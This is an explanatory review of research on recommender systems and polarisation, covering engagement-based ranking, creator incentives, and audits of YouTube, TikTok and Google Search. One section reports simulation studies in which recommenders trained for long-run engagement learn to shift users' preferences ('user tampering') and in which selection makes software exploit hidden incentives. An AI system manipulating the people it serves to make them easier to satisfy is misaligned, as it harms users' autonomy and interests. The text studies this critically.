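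The model's crucial assumption is that people with extreme views highlight more. In the simplest version of its formula, a user at the centre never highlights anything. The chance of highlighting a suitable item is 39% for a user one standard deviation from the centre and 86% for a user two standard deviations away. Users highlight only items close to their own views, so a large η gives people with extreme views more influence over what everyone sees. Raising η increases engagement, but also makes the average clicked item more extreme and widens the gap between what the left and the right read. Personalising the list for each side widens that gap further.

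The researchers call the movement away from the centre "misinformation", a stronger term than the model justifies. The model places the truth at the centre of public opinion and counts an item as less accurate the further it is from there, so it would rate a false but moderate claim as more accurate than an unpopular truth. The result about extreme content doesn't depend on this label.

Germano and colleagues propose a tax on likes and shares, which would make a high η less profitable for platforms. They also looked for the predicted effect in surveys from Italy and the United States around Facebook's 2018 "Meaningful Social Interactions" ranking change, which gave more weight to some forms of engagement. Ideological extremism and affective polarization rose more in the groups that used Facebook or formed opinions through the internet than among other respondents.

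The comparison removes the effects of anything that affected everyone equally, but not of events that affected internet users differently. Italy's general election in March 2018, weeks after Facebook announced the change, may have been one such event. The surveys therefore fit the model but don't show that the ranking caused the rise.

D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, tested the mechanism on people. In a first experiment, participants given a ranked list of news clicked more on items near the top and on items matching their views, and those with more extreme views highlighted more. This supports the assumption behind Germano and colleagues' result.

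In a second experiment, each participant's clicks and highlights changed the list that later participants saw. One version of the list counted only clicks and was the same for everyone. The other was strongly personalised and gave a strong reward for highlights. With the personalised version, people read news that was more extreme and that differed more between left and right. The researchers rely on simulations to separate the effects of personalisation and the reward for highlights, because the experiment changed both together.

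The main simulated scenarios use either no reward for highlighting or a huge one (η = 100), which gives a highlighted item 101 points and a clicked item one. D'Ignazi and colleagues also varied the reward in small steps and found the same tendency over a wide range. The experiment is good evidence that the loop works with real people on a small test site, though it measured only what they read and not whether they changed their minds. Germano and Gómez also co-wrote the study, so a test by another group would be valuable.

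### How a system can gain by changing its users

A recommender that predicts clicks can get better results because its predictions improve or because its users become easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a measure of accuracy doesn't distinguish between the two. Users become easier to predict if their interests narrow or if the less predictable ones leave. A news site that publishes inflammatory stories may drive away moderate readers and record the result as an improvement, since the remaining readers click reliably.

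Most recommenders have no direct way to exploit this, because their training rewards them only for the next click. Krueger and colleagues say the incentive is then hidden, meaning that changing users would improve the software's results but it doesn't learn to do so. They wanted to know whether a small change in training could make it learn to change users.

One of their tests is a simple game in which the software can defect or cooperate each round. Cooperating loses half a point in the current round but earns a full point in the next. The researchers programmed the software to count only the current round, so it should always defect. With ordinary training by small corrections, it did. They then trained many copies side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with duplicates of the best. Copies that had recently cooperated were collecting the extra point when they were compared,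 so they tended to survive. In large groups the software often ended up cooperating, although the researchers had not changed its goal. Software trained with Q-learning, another common method, sometimes cooperated even without this selection among copies.

The researchers then used the same selection in a simulated news service where showing an article always increased interest in its topic. Selection made the recommender more accurate and made users' interests change faster and further. The extra change appeared only once accuracy passed 60%, which suggests that weak recommenders can't find opportunities to change users' interests. The researchers built drift into the simulation, so interests would have changed without selection, but the experiment shows that selection can speed up the drift.

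Platforms do something similar when they try several rankings on different groups of users and keep the one with the best results. If a trial lasts long enough for a ranking to change its own users, the winner may be the ranking that changed them most profitably. This could happen without anyone at the company intending or noticing it. Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent the problem by moving the competing copies between groups, so that none benefited from changes it had caused. This worked in the game but not in the news simulation.

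The incentive becomes direct when a company trains a recommender for engagement over weeks or months, often by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over a series of steps. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared such a recommender with one that optimized only for the next choice. The simulated users gradually came to prefer what they expected the feed to offer. Users with certain preferences also chose less randomly, and a recommender could get more engagement from them.

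The researchers scored each recommender by engagement at the time, then rescored the same items by the preferences users had at the start. As a third standard, they used the preferences they estimated users would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

| Recommender | Engagement | Scored by initial preferences | Scored by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
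| Next choice only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender got about 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one by steering users towards a single region of preferences. Judged by users' original preferences, the items it recommended had slightly negative value. Penalizing the recommender for shifting preferences fixed most of this. The researchers describe the resulting loss of engagement as slight, but it was about 30%, which few companies would consider small.

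People's original preferences are not always the right standard. Someone who learns to love opera through a music app may be grateful for the change. Carroll and colleagues accept this, so they also compare users' preferences with what those preferences might have become without a recommender. They estimate this using random recommendations, which are a crude stand-in for having no recommender.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) reached a similar conclusion using a different method in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. They diagrammed cause and effect in a media recommender and found that it could earn more reward by changing users' preferences. In their simulation, a standard Q-learning program learned to do this through its choice of recommendations, which they call user tampering. They also argue that fixes for related problems, such as software interfering with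 its own reward signal, don't work for user tampering.

None of these experiments shows a deployed recommender shifting people's preferences to make them more profitable. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much this happens in practice, and they had deliberately built a setting in which shifting preferences would improve the recommender's results. But companies have worked on methods that could produce this effect. Carroll and colleagues cite work by YouTube and Meta on reinforcement learning for recommendations, with large gains in performance.

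Rising engagement would not prove the point either, since a feed that got better at serving people would also produce it. A convincing test, which only the platforms are well placed to run, would randomly assign users to long-run and short-run rankings for many months and measure their preferences separately from their clicks. It would then check whether the long-run ranking had moved people towards tastes that were easier to satisfy.

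### Creators learn what spreads

Creators respond to rankings much more openly than users do, by making more of whatever got views. In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (2026), David Clementson, a communication researcher at the University of Georgia, describes ranking by engagement as a selection environment that rewards some messages. Posters learn from the rewards, and over time the supply of messages changes for everybody. This can happen even if creators don't understand the algorithm, as long as they repeat their own successes or copy other people's.

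A small advantage in ranking can greatly change what gets posted when creators respond to it. Suppose 10% of posts on a network are angry and the ranking gives an angry post 20% more reach than a calm one. Each month, creators adjust so that the mix of new posts matches the mix of last month's reach. The ratio of angry to calm posts then grows by a factor of 1.2 a month, from 1 to 9 at the start to about 1 to 1 after 12 months. If creators had not adjusted, the ranking would have raised the angry share of what people saw only from 10% to about 12%, so almost all of the change in this example comes from creators. Real creators adjust less mechanically, some would rather lose views than post angrily, and audiences may tire of anger.

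Clementson argues that such a change could be serious even where experiments find that ranking has little short-term effect on a person's beliefs. A user who switches to a chronological feed still reads posts by people who learned to write for the algorithmic one. His article is a commentary that proposes the mechanism more than it measures it. An increase in angry posts could also have other causes. Politics may have become angrier, or there may always have been an audience for anger that older media did not serve. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to follow the same creators before and after a change in ranking.

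Professional producers respond to data too. Chaney and colleagues noted that Amazon and Netflix were already making content based on how their customers behaved, so recommendations could affect what content was made.

### When creators compete for an audience

Many models of competition between creators treat users' tastes as fixed and predict what creators will make to attract them. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) lets the opinions of both users and creators change. Users respond to friends and to the creators they watch, but are always pulled to some extent towards their first opinion, much like the anchor b in the drift example. Creators also have an anchor, and move towards the opinions of their audience. If the recommender simply matches users with the creators closest to their views, the creators form separate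 clusters.

A simplified example shows how a recommender can push creators apart. Users are spread evenly along an opinion scale from −1 to 1, and two creators start near the middle, at −0.1 and 0.1. The recommender gives each user the nearer creator, so one gets everybody on the left and the other everybody on the right. Their audiences' average opinions are −0.5 and 0.5. If the creators follow their audiences and aren't strongly attached to their original positions, they end up at those averages. If both had heard from all users, both would have moved to 0.

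This split makes users better off on average, if they like creators who agree with them, because the average distance between a user and their creator falls from 0.41 to 0.25. A user at 0.9 is now 0.4 away from their creator instead of 0.8. But a user just to the right of centre, who used to watch a creator about 0.1 away, now watches one about 0.5 away. People in the middle see more partisan content without having asked for it, while people at the edges see content more moderate than their own views. Personalisation produces two camps here, but it doesn't push either towards the extreme.

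Schüepp and colleagues propose a recommender that also considers the opinions of a user's friends, then friends of friends, and so on. Widening this circle produces fewer clusters but leaves users less satisfied. That trade-off follows partly from defining satisfaction as how closely a creator agrees with the user. The model doesn't account for users enjoying a good argument or learning from an unfamiliar view.

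### How much creators can persuade

The political slant of what creators make matters more if they can change people's minds. In *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether they can during the 2024 US elections. They recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 who regularly used Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. From August to December, they encouraged randomly chosen participants to follow five creators suited to their interests. Some got progressive creators who mostly covered politics. Others got progressive-minded creators who mostly covered subjects such as food or fashion and only occasionally made a video about a political issue. A placebo group got creators who almost never discussed politics, and one control group got no creators to follow.

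A recommendation alone increased viewing only modestly, so the researchers also offered some participants nine quizzes on the creators' non-political videos, with $20 for correct answers on each quiz. These participants watched an average of 11 to 15 videos per creator, or roughly 55 to 75 in all. The main results come from this group.

The progressive creators moved their followers' policy views to the left by about 0.1 standard deviations compared with the placebo group. In January 2025, these participants were also about 10 percentage points more likely to direct donations to liberal rather than conservative causes, an effect of 0.15 standard deviations. People who followed the mostly political creators were several points more likely to report voting for Kamala Harris. Neither kind of progressive creator had a detectable effect on turnout, protest or other participation.

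The placebo group unexpectedly became more conservative. The quizzes had increased social media use by about 10%, and the researchers think these fairly liberal young people spent the extra time on platforms where right-leaning content was doing well. If so, the rest of the feed was also changing people's views. The placebo group's move to the right accounts for some of the 0.1 s.d. gap in policy views. The donation result doesn't have this problem, because it was similar when the comparison was with people who received no intervention.

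Chmel and colleagues consider the effects they measured at least as large as those of other political messages, including typical campaign outreach. Paid viewers might be harder to persuade than people who choose a creator themselves, so the effects could be larger in ordinary use. But few people would normally follow five new creators at once and study for a quiz on them, so the effects could also be smaller.

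The experiment also offers some evidence about the loops in data and opinions. Months of watching progressive creators did not noticeably change the political mix of everything else participants watched. A recommender that quickly amplified every new interest should have led them to more progressive content beyond those five creators. The shifts in attitude were larger around the election than in January. This may reflect anchoring, with people returning towards their old views, but the end of the campaign could also explain it.

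Mostly non-political creators changed policy views about as much as political creators did, with far fewer political videos. Followers found the mostly non-political creators more informative and trustworthy. A ranking that rewards replies and shares may therefore favour political posts that are not the most persuasive, such as angry posts over the occasional political video from a cook with a loyal audience.

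## What video recommendations lead people to watch and believe

Chmel and colleagues paid people to watch particular creators, but viewers ordinarily find many of their videos through recommendations, so a creator's influence depends partly on who is shown their videos. The best-known worry is that YouTube leads people down rabbit holes. Researchers have tested that claim since 2019 with steadily better methods, and some have also measured whether slanted recommendations change what people think.

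### How much viewing follows recommendations

Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, said at a trade show in January 2018 that recommendations drove 70% of viewing time on the platform (Tubefilter, 2018). Academic papers have repeated that figure for years. YouTube also says on its official blog that recommendations drive more viewing than subscriptions or search, according to *On Online Attention Dynamics* (2022).

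In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, 81% of YouTube users said they watched recommended videos at least occasionally, but only 15% said they did so regularly. The survey and YouTube's figure could both be right, because YouTube's figure measures hours rather than people, and heavy viewers watch far more hours than others. The next video may also start automatically, and many people probably don't think of that as following a recommendation.

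Neither figure measures how much viewing the recommendations cause. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of someone who visits Amazon for winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat. The shopper might have searched for a hat anyway. Similarly, a football fan who clicks on last night's highlights on YouTube's homepage would probably have looked for them. The figures can also miss viewing that recommendations did cause, because someone who discovers a channel through a recommendation and then subscribes will later count as a viewer who came through a subscription.

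TikTok's "For You" feed consists almost entirely of recommendations, so it is more useful to ask how closely they fit the individual. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) analysed 9.2 million video views from 347 users who had requested their records under European data protection law and donated them. The study counted a video as personalised if it matched something in the user's earlier behaviour, for example by sharing a hashtag with a video the user had liked. By this measure, 30% to 50% of the first thousand videos reflected the user's interests. The true share could be higher, because hashtags miss many reasons for choosing a video, or lower, because popular hashtags sometimes match by chance.

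Vombatkere and colleagues found that likes and follows personalised the feed most. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues repeated older tests with automated accounts in early 2025 for *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025). They found that watching a video had the strongest effect, which grew when the accounts watched it for longer or more than once. The results may differ because TikTok changed or because of the method. Records the researchers later obtained from TikTok suggested that it had ignored some of the accounts' likes, and the follow button did not seem to work on the website even for ordinary users. The researchers could also get completely different findings from the same data by using another measure of personalisation. Researchers therefore need to repeat TikTok audits before anyone relies on them.

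In December 2025, RTTNews reported that the video-editing firm Kapwing had opened a new YouTube account and found that 104 of the first 500 recommended videos were low-quality AI-generated material. One account is a very small sample, but the result suggests what YouTube may recommend before it has information about a viewer's tastes.

### Commenters who moved towards the far right

*Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019) was the first large test of the rabbit-hole claim. It compared three groups of channels. The "Intellectual Dark Web" consisted of academics and podcast hosts who discussed controversial subjects such as race and IQ. The "Alt-lite" consisted of right-wing activists who often entertained white supremacist ideas but denied being white supremacists. The "Alt-right" openly supported ideas such as a white ethnostate. According to the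 rabbit-hole claim, the first two groups were gateways to the third.

YouTube doesn't publish what individuals watch, so the researchers used more than 72 million comments on 330,925 videos. About 40% of the people who commented on Alt-right videos in 2018 had commented only on videos from the two milder groups in some earlier year. People who had started with large media channels never made up more than 6%.

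Of the people who commented only on the milder groups between 2006 and 2012 and whom the researchers could still follow in 2018, about 10% had commented on one or two Alt-right videos and about 4% on three or more. Most had not moved to the Alt-right, but commenters on the milder groups were still more likely to do so than people who commented on media channels.

Comments show which channels people reached but not how they found them. People may have found them through a recommendation, a link from another website or a debate between two creators. Some people's politics may have changed first, particularly around the 2016 election. The Alt-right channels were also growing, so curious viewers had more to find. All of these explanations predict the same pattern of comments.

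Ribeiro and colleagues collected more than 2 million YouTube recommendations between May and July 2019 and simulated a viewer who followed them at random for five steps. When the viewer started from an Alt-lite channel and followed recommended channels, they came across an Alt-right channel about once in 25 tries. When the viewer followed recommended videos instead, this happened about once in 2,000 tries. Even that rate may be too high, because the simulation ignored videos from channels outside the study, which made up more than three quarters of the recommended videos.

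But the simulated viewer had no viewing history, and real recommendations depend on one. *Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content* found the same weakness in most early studies. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that personalisation could produce completely different results and say their work explains little about why people moved.

### Automated accounts with political histories

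Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, dealt with this by giving each sock puppet a watch history. They trained 100,000 sock puppets, from very left-wing to very right-wing, on 100 videos each. They scored each video from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right) based on which politicians and commentators the people who shared it followed on Twitter.

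The homepages largely matched the accounts' politics. For very left-wing accounts, the first recommendation was left-wing or very left-wing 77% of the time. The equivalent figure for very right-wing accounts was 82%. Still, 16% of the first recommendations to very left-wing accounts leaned right.

The accounts then followed YouTube's "up next" suggestions for 20 videos. On average, the left-wing videos that very left-wing accounts watched moved from −0.75 to −0.79, and the right-wing videos that very right-wing accounts watched moved from 0.77 to 0.79. These changes are statistically significant but far smaller than a steep rabbit hole would produce. However, very right-wing accounts received 37% more very right-wing videos by the end of the chain, while very left-wing accounts had no such increase in very left-wing videos.

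Haroon and colleagues also counted recommendations from channels that earlier studies had listed as problematic. The share rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, and 36% of the accounts were shown at least one. Even a 2% chance at each of 20 steps would show such a channel to a third of accounts at least once. The list is broad. It combines QAnon and white-identity channels with socialist ones and with the Intellectual Dark Web, where Ribeiro and colleagues had placed Joe Rogan's podcast. The rate for videos that are extremist in the ordinary sense must therefore be lower.

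Researchers who have audited YouTube disagree about which political side its recommendations favour. Haroon and colleagues found signs of a tilt to the right, since even accounts trained on equal amounts of left-wing and right-wing videos received mostly right-leaning recommendations. Ibrahim and colleagues (2023) used 360 automated accounts in six political groups and concluded that the algorithm leans left in the United States. The studies trained their accounts differently and used different political categories, and any measured tilt depends on where researchers place the centre. Neither result is strong enough to show that YouTube favours one party.

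An account that always accepts the next suggestion also behaves unlike most people, who ignore many of the videos YouTube offers them.

### Who watches extreme videos

Browsing panels, in which volunteers let researchers record the pages they visit, show what people actually choose. Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues published a large panel study in 2021. According to the summary in *Deradicalizing YouTube* (2022), most people who watched far-right videos reached them from search results, the homepage or another website, rather than through a chain of recommendations. This is evidence against the rabbit hole as critics usually describe it, but recommendations may still play a part, because YouTube also personalises the homepage.

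Chen, Nyhan and colleagues used a browser extension to record the pages people visited and the recommendations YouTube showed them (*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube videos*, 2022). Few people watched extremist channels. Those who did tended to subscribe to them already, and were more likely to hold hostile views of women or to resent racial minorities. When these people watched extremist videos, YouTube recommended more of them. The recommender was therefore showing such videos mainly to people who had already chosen them, although it might have first introduced some of those people to the channels.

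### Bots that copy a real viewer

A panel shows what people watched but not what they would have watched if they had just followed YouTube's suggestions. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots*, combined panel data with bots to make this comparison. They chose 125 sequences of 120 videos each that Americans had watched on desktop computers between October 2021 and December 2022. Of these, 32 were centrist and 93 contained a lot of far-right material. Such far-right histories made up only about 1% of the full collection, so a random sample would have included very few.

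For each history, four bots logged in to separate YouTube accounts and watched its first 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then kept following the real person's history for another 60 videos. The second always took the top suggestion in the sidebar, the third picked a sidebar suggestion at random, and the fourth picked a random video from the homepage. The researchers usually repeated the procedure two or three times per history, because YouTube doesn't give identical accounts identical recommendations.

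The researchers scored each video by the politics of its channel, on a scale where zero is the centre and the standard deviation is 0.08. The table shows the baseline gaps from their statistical model. Each gap is the score of the videos the real person chose minus the score of the videos the bot reached through recommendations, so a positive gap means the person's choices were more partisan.

| How the bot chose videos | Gap | Gap in s.d. |
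|---|---:|---:|
| Top sidebar suggestion | 0.029 | 0.36 |
| Random sidebar suggestion | 0.016 | 0.20 |
| Random homepage suggestion | 0.047 | 0.59 |

All three bots ended up with less partisan videos than the person they had copied. The gap was small for centrist viewers and grew with the number of far-right videos in the first 60. The gap did not change as the bots watched more, so the recommendations weren't gradually leading them to more partisan videos. The researchers found similar results for far-left viewers and for bots that also subscribed to a far-right viewer's favourite channels.

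This is compatible with the like-minded homepages that Haroon and colleagues found, because a homepage can match a viewer's politics and still be milder than what the viewer picks. YouTube may put partisans in a mild filter bubble without leading them down a rabbit hole of increasingly extreme videos.

In a second experiment, the researchers tested how quickly YouTube's recommendations change when a viewer's preferences do. Bots watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist's. After about 30 centrist videos, the sidebar recommendations were indistinguishable from those for a centrist. The homepage also became moderate on average after about 30 videos, but still showed an occasional far-right video after 90. When the bots had watched 120 videos from the far-right history instead of 30, the sidebar changed just as quickly but the homepage took longer. People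 can therefore leave a topic behind, provided they actively watch something else.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that viewing mostly reflects people's own preferences. That goes a little further than their experiment allows, because the real viewing histories came from people who were using YouTube with its recommendations. Suppose YouTube offers someone ten videos, two of them far-right, and the person always picks one of those two. A bot choosing at random will usually watch something milder, and the researchers would attribute the difference to the person's preferences. But without recommendations, the person might never have found either video. The study shows convincingly that following recommendations alone led to milder videos than heavy partisans actually watched, but it can't show what those people would have watched without recommendations.

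The methods also have practical limits. The histories exclude viewing on phones, and the bots watched several months' worth of videos in two or three days. Scoring each channel as a whole hides differences among its videos.

### Why the date of a YouTube study matters

YouTube made substantial changes to its recommender in 2019. According to Hosseinmardi and colleagues, the company claimed that the changes had cut the time people spent watching "borderline content and harmful misinformation" by 50% to 70%. If that is true, audits from 2023 tested a system that YouTube had already changed in the way critics wanted, so they can't show that the critics were wrong in 2018.

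The earlier evidence doesn't show that the critics were right either. The comments that Ribeiro and colleagues analyzed go back well before the changes, but their recommendation data all come from May to July 2019. They note that YouTube could have promoted Alt-right videos more widely before then. Researchers can't now rebuild the old recommender to check. The current version has also become harder to study because, according to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), YouTube has withdrawn some of the data access that made earlier audits possible.

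### Politics on TikTok and YouTube Shorts

Short-video feeds leave viewers less choice, because the app plays one video after another instead of offering a list. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports 323 successful test runs on TikTok in New York, Texas and Georgia over the 27 weeks before the election. In each run, a new account usually watched up to 400 Democratic or Republican videos on the first day and then watched its "For You" feed for six days. Some accounts in Georgia skipped the political videos and served as a neutral comparison.

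Republican accounts received about 11.5% more videos from their own side than Democratic accounts did from theirs. Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more videos from the other side than Republican accounts did, mostly attacks on Democrats. Democratic accounts saw videos attacking Democrats at a rate of 14.2%, while Republican accounts saw videos attacking Republicans at a rate of 5.8%. Differences in likes, comments, views and follower numbers did not explain the skew.

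Something other than a preference built into the ranking could still be the cause. Eight of the 12 channels used to train the Democratic accounts belonged to officeholders, while those used to train the Republican accounts more often belonged to independent creators. TikTok may have treated an interest in politicians' official videos differently from an interest in political entertainers. The researchers also classified videos by their transcripts, which existed for only about a quarter of the recommendations.

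The researchers created fresh accounts every week, and those created closer to the election received more videos from their own side. The increase therefore wasn't a rabbit hole, which would require an account's viewing history to build up over time. Within a single run, political recommendations jumped after the first day and then declined, though they stayed above the level for neutral accounts.

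The topic makes a large difference. For *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), Pecher, Tuna and colleagues ran 68 accounts in September 2025 and January 2026. The accounts searched for videos on a divisive topic, then watched their feeds for up to an hour a day. A language model picked out the videos that suited each account, which the account then watched in full, liked and bookmarked. Most accounts also did this with cooking videos, which served as a neutral alternative.

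When the accounts had first searched for both cooking and a divisive topic, cooking videos dominated their feeds. When they had searched only for a divisive topic, the number of videos they received on it varied widely by topic. Over 15 days, the eight US politics accounts received 5,117 political videos, which made up roughly 60% to 80% of their feeds. The eight flat-earth accounts received 735 videos on their topic, the eight vaccine accounts 126, and the eight climate accounts six. Pecher and colleagues think TikTok may be suppressing topics associated with misinformation. If so, it is also suppressing accurate videos about climate change and vaccines, since half of the accounts on those topics looked for the side that accepts the science.

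Accounts that liked videos from only one side of US politics mostly kept receiving videos from that side and did not drift towards either party. Four accounts that liked videos from both sides received mostly left-leaning videos and drifted slightly further left. This is nearly the reverse of the Republican skew in 2024. The researchers suggest that news events during the test may have been responsible. Four accounts over about ten days are not enough to establish a lasting bias.

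Another audit, *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), found in a pilot that passively watching partisan videos did not noticeably personalise an account's feed by politics. The researchers also had to make their accounts search for political channels. Personalising a feed by politics may therefore take stronger signals than personalising it by recipes, at least on a new account.

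On Shorts, YouTube's short-video feed, political topics also fade quickly. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (2025) started from videos about the South China Sea and Taiwan's election. The recommendations lost most of their connection to the topic after the first step and moved to entertainment. Cakmak and Agarwal (2025) compared still images from successive videos in *A Keyframe-Based Approach for Auditing Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* and also found that topics drifted, in different ways for political and general content. *Efficient Data Retrieval and Comparative Bias Analysis of Recommendation Algorithms for YouTube* (2025) found that Shorts moved to high-engagement videos sooner and more strongly than ordinary YouTube did. But that study's accounts did not react to what they saw, so it provides little evidence of how Shorts treats someone who wants political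 videos.

Entertainment seems to displace news on ordinary YouTube too. In *Auditing Entertainment Traps on YouTube*, Huang and Yang (2024) analysed 1.7 million recommendations from 2019 and found that they could pull users away from news. Recommendations may affect people with little interest in politics more by showing them less of it than by pushing them left or right.

### Nudging YouTube towards news

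If recommendations draw people away from news, changing them should bring some people back. Yu, Haroon and colleagues tested this in *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube* (2024) with 2,142 frequent YouTube users, who used a browser extension for a month. In the first week, the extension only recorded what they saw and watched. For the next two weeks, one group's extension played videos from reliable and politically balanced news channels in a hidden tab, so that YouTube would treat the user as interested in news. A second group saw a banner about the benefits of following the news, with a link to YouTube's news section. A control group saw no change.

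The banner had no observable effect. The hidden videos led YouTube to recommend more news, and people watched more of it. Their viewing also became more politically varied, especially for conservatives, and some of the change lasted after the hidden videos stopped. People did not spend less time on YouTube. Because the researchers assigned the groups at random, this is much better evidence that recommendations change what people watch than the 70% figure is.

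These users had not asked for news and ignored a direct appeal to watch it, yet they watched it when it appeared among their recommendations. Their behavior qualifies the conclusion that viewing mostly reflects preferences. Yu and colleagues found that recommendations influenced later viewing more than viewing influenced later recommendations.

People's opinions hardly changed, and the researchers found no effect on political participation, accuracy of beliefs, affective polarization or support for democratic norms. Balanced news from established outlets would probably not polarize anyone in a few weeks, so more one-sided videos could have different effects.

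### A more slanted YouTube and political opinions

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested one-sided recommendations directly in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They built an imitation of YouTube with real videos and recommendations from the site, and 8,883 Americans used it across four experiments. The first experiment was about gun control and the others about the minimum wage.

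In the first three experiments, participants answered questions about their opinions and came back a week later to watch videos. Liberals and conservatives started with a video from their own side, while moderates started with a random one. Participants then chose each next video from four recommendations, and could watch up to five videos in all. Half of them got two recommendations that agreed with the video they had just seen and two that disagreed, while the other half got three that agreed and one that disagreed. Participants had to watch at least 30 seconds of each video and spent 23 minutes on average. Afterward, they answered the same questions about their opinions again.

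Compared with balanced recommendations, the slanted ones raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by about 6 percentage points and lowered it by about 12 points among conservatives. Nearly all the effects on policy opinion, measured on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), were too small to distinguish from zero. The exceptions came from one of the minimum-wage experiments, where slanted recommendations made conservatives 0.03 more conservative and moved moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05. Affective polarization and trust in the media showed no consistent change.

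The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" idea by showing participants a fixed sequence of videos on one side of the minimum-wage debate. The videos either stayed equally extreme or became steadily more so, and the increase in extremity made no detectable difference. But a single sitting did change moderates' opinions, depending on whether they watched liberal or conservative videos.

### Short sessions and small groups

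Twenty-three minutes is very little compared with years of watching YouTube, but Liu and colleagues reply that most persuasion experiments are much shorter. They reviewed a decade of experiments in *PNAS*, which also published theirs, and found a median exposure of 101 seconds. Many of those experiments still changed people's opinions. Their own could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 on the scale from 0 to 1, and the choice of starting video produced effects two or three times that size.

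This is good evidence that a single evening of slanted recommendations does not transform people. It is weaker evidence about the recommender, because the two versions differed by only one recommendation in four. Participants chose at most four videos after the first, so a difference of 12 percentage points comes to about half a video per person. The researchers call the slanted version dramatic, but a difference of half a video is unlikely to have a visible effect unless the video is very persuasive.

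Among moderates, the starting video had a detectable effect on opinions when the recommendations were slanted, but not when they were balanced. One explanation is that slanted recommendations kept people watching the side they happened to start on, while balanced ones showed them both. The experiments don't test that explanation directly. If it is right, recommendations play a modest role in persuasion, even though few of the direct comparisons found an effect.

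Liu and colleagues agree that they can't rule out effects from months or years of use. Chmel and colleagues' months-long experiment suggests that longer exposure can matter, though it tested particular creators rather than a ranking. Also, unlike the real YouTube, the imitation site doesn't adapt its recommendations to each person's history.

These experiments could also miss an effect on a small group of vulnerable viewers. If slanted recommendations moved one viewer in a hundred by half the length of the opinion scale, and no one else, the average would change by 0.005 of its length, far too little for the experiments to detect. Liu and colleagues found no larger effects when they compared viewers by age, education, political interest and YouTube use, but such a small group might not share any of those characteristics. For ethical reasons, the researchers also avoided subjects such as white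 nationalism and vaccine scepticism, the ones that most worry people about YouTube.

Recruiting more people from the general public would be difficult, as the researchers had trouble finding enough participants even for sessions of this length. Chen and colleagues found that extremist channels have a small and already sympathetic audience, so it may be more practical to recruit people who have just begun watching such channels. A study could follow them for a year, with a random half receiving fewer recommendations for these channels.

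## How search results confirm what people already think

A search bubble can come from personalisation or from the words the user types. With personalisation, two people can type the same query and get different results, as Pariser's friends did when they searched for "BP". But someone who searches for "caffeine health risks" will also get different pages from someone who searches for "caffeine health benefits", even with personalisation turned off.

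### The same query from different people

An early audit of Google found that personalisation changed 11.7% of results on average, according to *Auditing Google's Search Algorithm* (2024). Logging in changed the order of results, and location changed which results appeared, with dramatic differences between countries. Recent searches also affected later ones, so someone who looks for a clothes shop right after searching for "Hawaii" may get shops in Hawaii, wherever they are.

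*Digital Gatekeeping* (2025), an audit of searches about the Israel–Palestine conflict, describes earlier findings on political personalisation as mixed. Some audits found that a user's political profile made no significant difference to search results, while more recent ones suggest that it can influence their slant, especially in the top news listings.

For *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022), later published in *Nature*, Robertson, Green and colleagues asked Americans to install a browser extension around the 2018 and 2020 elections. The extension saved the results pages Google showed to 276 people in 2018 and 459 in 2020. The researchers also recorded which results people followed and which sites they visited, whether or not they came from Google. They scored each news site from −1 (shared only by Democrats on Twitter) to 1 (shared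 only by Republicans). The table shows the gap between the average strong Republican and the average strong Democrat.

| News sites | Gap in 2018 | Gap in 2020 |
|---|---:|---:|
| In the results Google showed | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| In the results people followed | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| In all browsing | 0.206 | 0.134 |

In 2020, the gap in what Google showed was about the distance between *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times*, while the gap in all browsing was about the distance between Fox News and Breitbart. People therefore chose more partisan news than Google offered them. Another browsing study, *Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022), found that Google Search brought news sites a more politically mixed audience than they had without it.

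Robertson and colleagues recorded only the first page of results on desktop computers, and their scores can't distinguish between articles on the same site. Their study is still good evidence that Google was not showing Democrats and Republicans very different results. Differences in people's queries and demographics explained most of the small gap in what they saw. The researchers reasonably treat the query as the user's choice, but the search engine decides how closely to follow its wording.

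### How a belief gets into a query

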